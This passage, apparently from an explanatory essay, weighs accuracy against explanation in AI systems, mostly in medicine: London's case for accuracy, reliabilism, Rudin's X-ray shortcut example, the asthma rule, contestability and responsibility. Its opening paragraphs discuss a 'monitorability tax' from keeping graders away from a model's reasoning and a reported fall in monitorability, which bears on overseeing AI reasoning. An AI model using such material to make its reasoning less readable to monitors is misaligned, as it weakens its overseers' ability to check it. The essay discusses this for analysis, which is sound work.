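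Their result suggests that a developer who puts no pressure on the reasoning loses some capability, at least compared with one who applies exactly the right amount. They suggest that developers may have to accept this loss, which they call a "monitorability tax". The tax is hard to measure at full scale because doing so would take two large models that differed only in whether graders had seen the reasoning. No company appears to have published such a comparison for its leading model.

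If designs that do more of a model's work in unreadable internal numbers turn out to be faster or more accurate, developers may also have to give up those gains. OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which shows that keeping graders away from a model's reasoning is not enough by itself to keep that reasoning informative.

Whatever the loss in performance, limits on opacity mainly protect the people who monitor and test models, since most operators never see the raw reasoning. A police officer or doctor would benefit indirectly if developers used the reasoning to find and fix a fault before releasing the model.

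### Should accuracy come before explanation in medicine?

Even an exact measurement of how much performance is lost by limiting opacity wouldn't settle whether the limits are justified. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should not put explanation ahead of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because it worked. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is so incomplete, careful tests of a system's accuracy are a better guide than an account of how it works. Requiring explanations could deprive patients of a better diagnosis.

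Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this view a philosophical basis in 2021. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if the system has passed suitable tests, holds up under small changes, has a good track record and fits with expert knowledge. They also doubt that transparency solves the problem, since people would then need a reason to trust the method that made the system transparent. But they don't conclude that doctors should always act on a reliable output, because what is good for a patient also depends on her values and circumstances.

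One reply is that a system may be reliable only in the conditions where it was tested. Rudin cites a neural network that read X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of equipment rather than anything about the patient's body. Such a network might work well in one hospital and badly in another. An interpretable model would have revealed the problem, though Rudin accepts that a post hoc explanation might have too. London's supporters could answer that hospitals should retest a system whenever the equipment or the patients change, which is a good answer if someone notices the change and pays for the test.

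The asthma rule is a harder case, because using the model would change the care patients receive. The rule would have looked accurate in tests on old records. A clinical trial that used the model to decide whom to admit could have exposed the problem, but only by sending home some asthmatic patients who needed intensive care. London's comparison with drugs therefore supports testing how patients fare when doctors use a system, as well as how accurately it predicts past cases. Inspecting a model first could make such a trial safer.

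Another reply is that people need reasons to challenge a decision. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) quotes a 2020 European Parliament study that called for individual explanations specific enough for people to contest harmful decisions made with their data, but said this duty must be balanced against "the need to use the most effective technologies". A patient who is refused a treatment needs to know whether the system used the wrong test result, which she can't learn from being told that it is right 92% of the time. This is a strong argument for giving her an explanation, but it would hold even if explanations didn't reduce over-reliance among doctors.

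Critics also ask who is responsible when an opaque system is wrong. It seems unfair to blame a doctor for following a recommendation she could not judge. Rudin adds that a company can profit from a complicated risk score while a prisoner serves extra years because of a mistake in it. If accuracy replaces explanation, responsibility has to shift towards the people who tested and approved the system, including the regulator where device review has replaced review by the doctor. A law could shift responsibility this way, but it would have to do so explicitly.

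Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a measured trade-off between accuracy and interpretability doesn't directly imply a conflict between the values people attach to them. In the pneumonia models, for example, some of what gave the network its higher score would have put patients in danger. A hospital choosing between an opaque and an interpretable model should therefore compare how patients fare when its own doctors use each one, and how much time the doctors spend.
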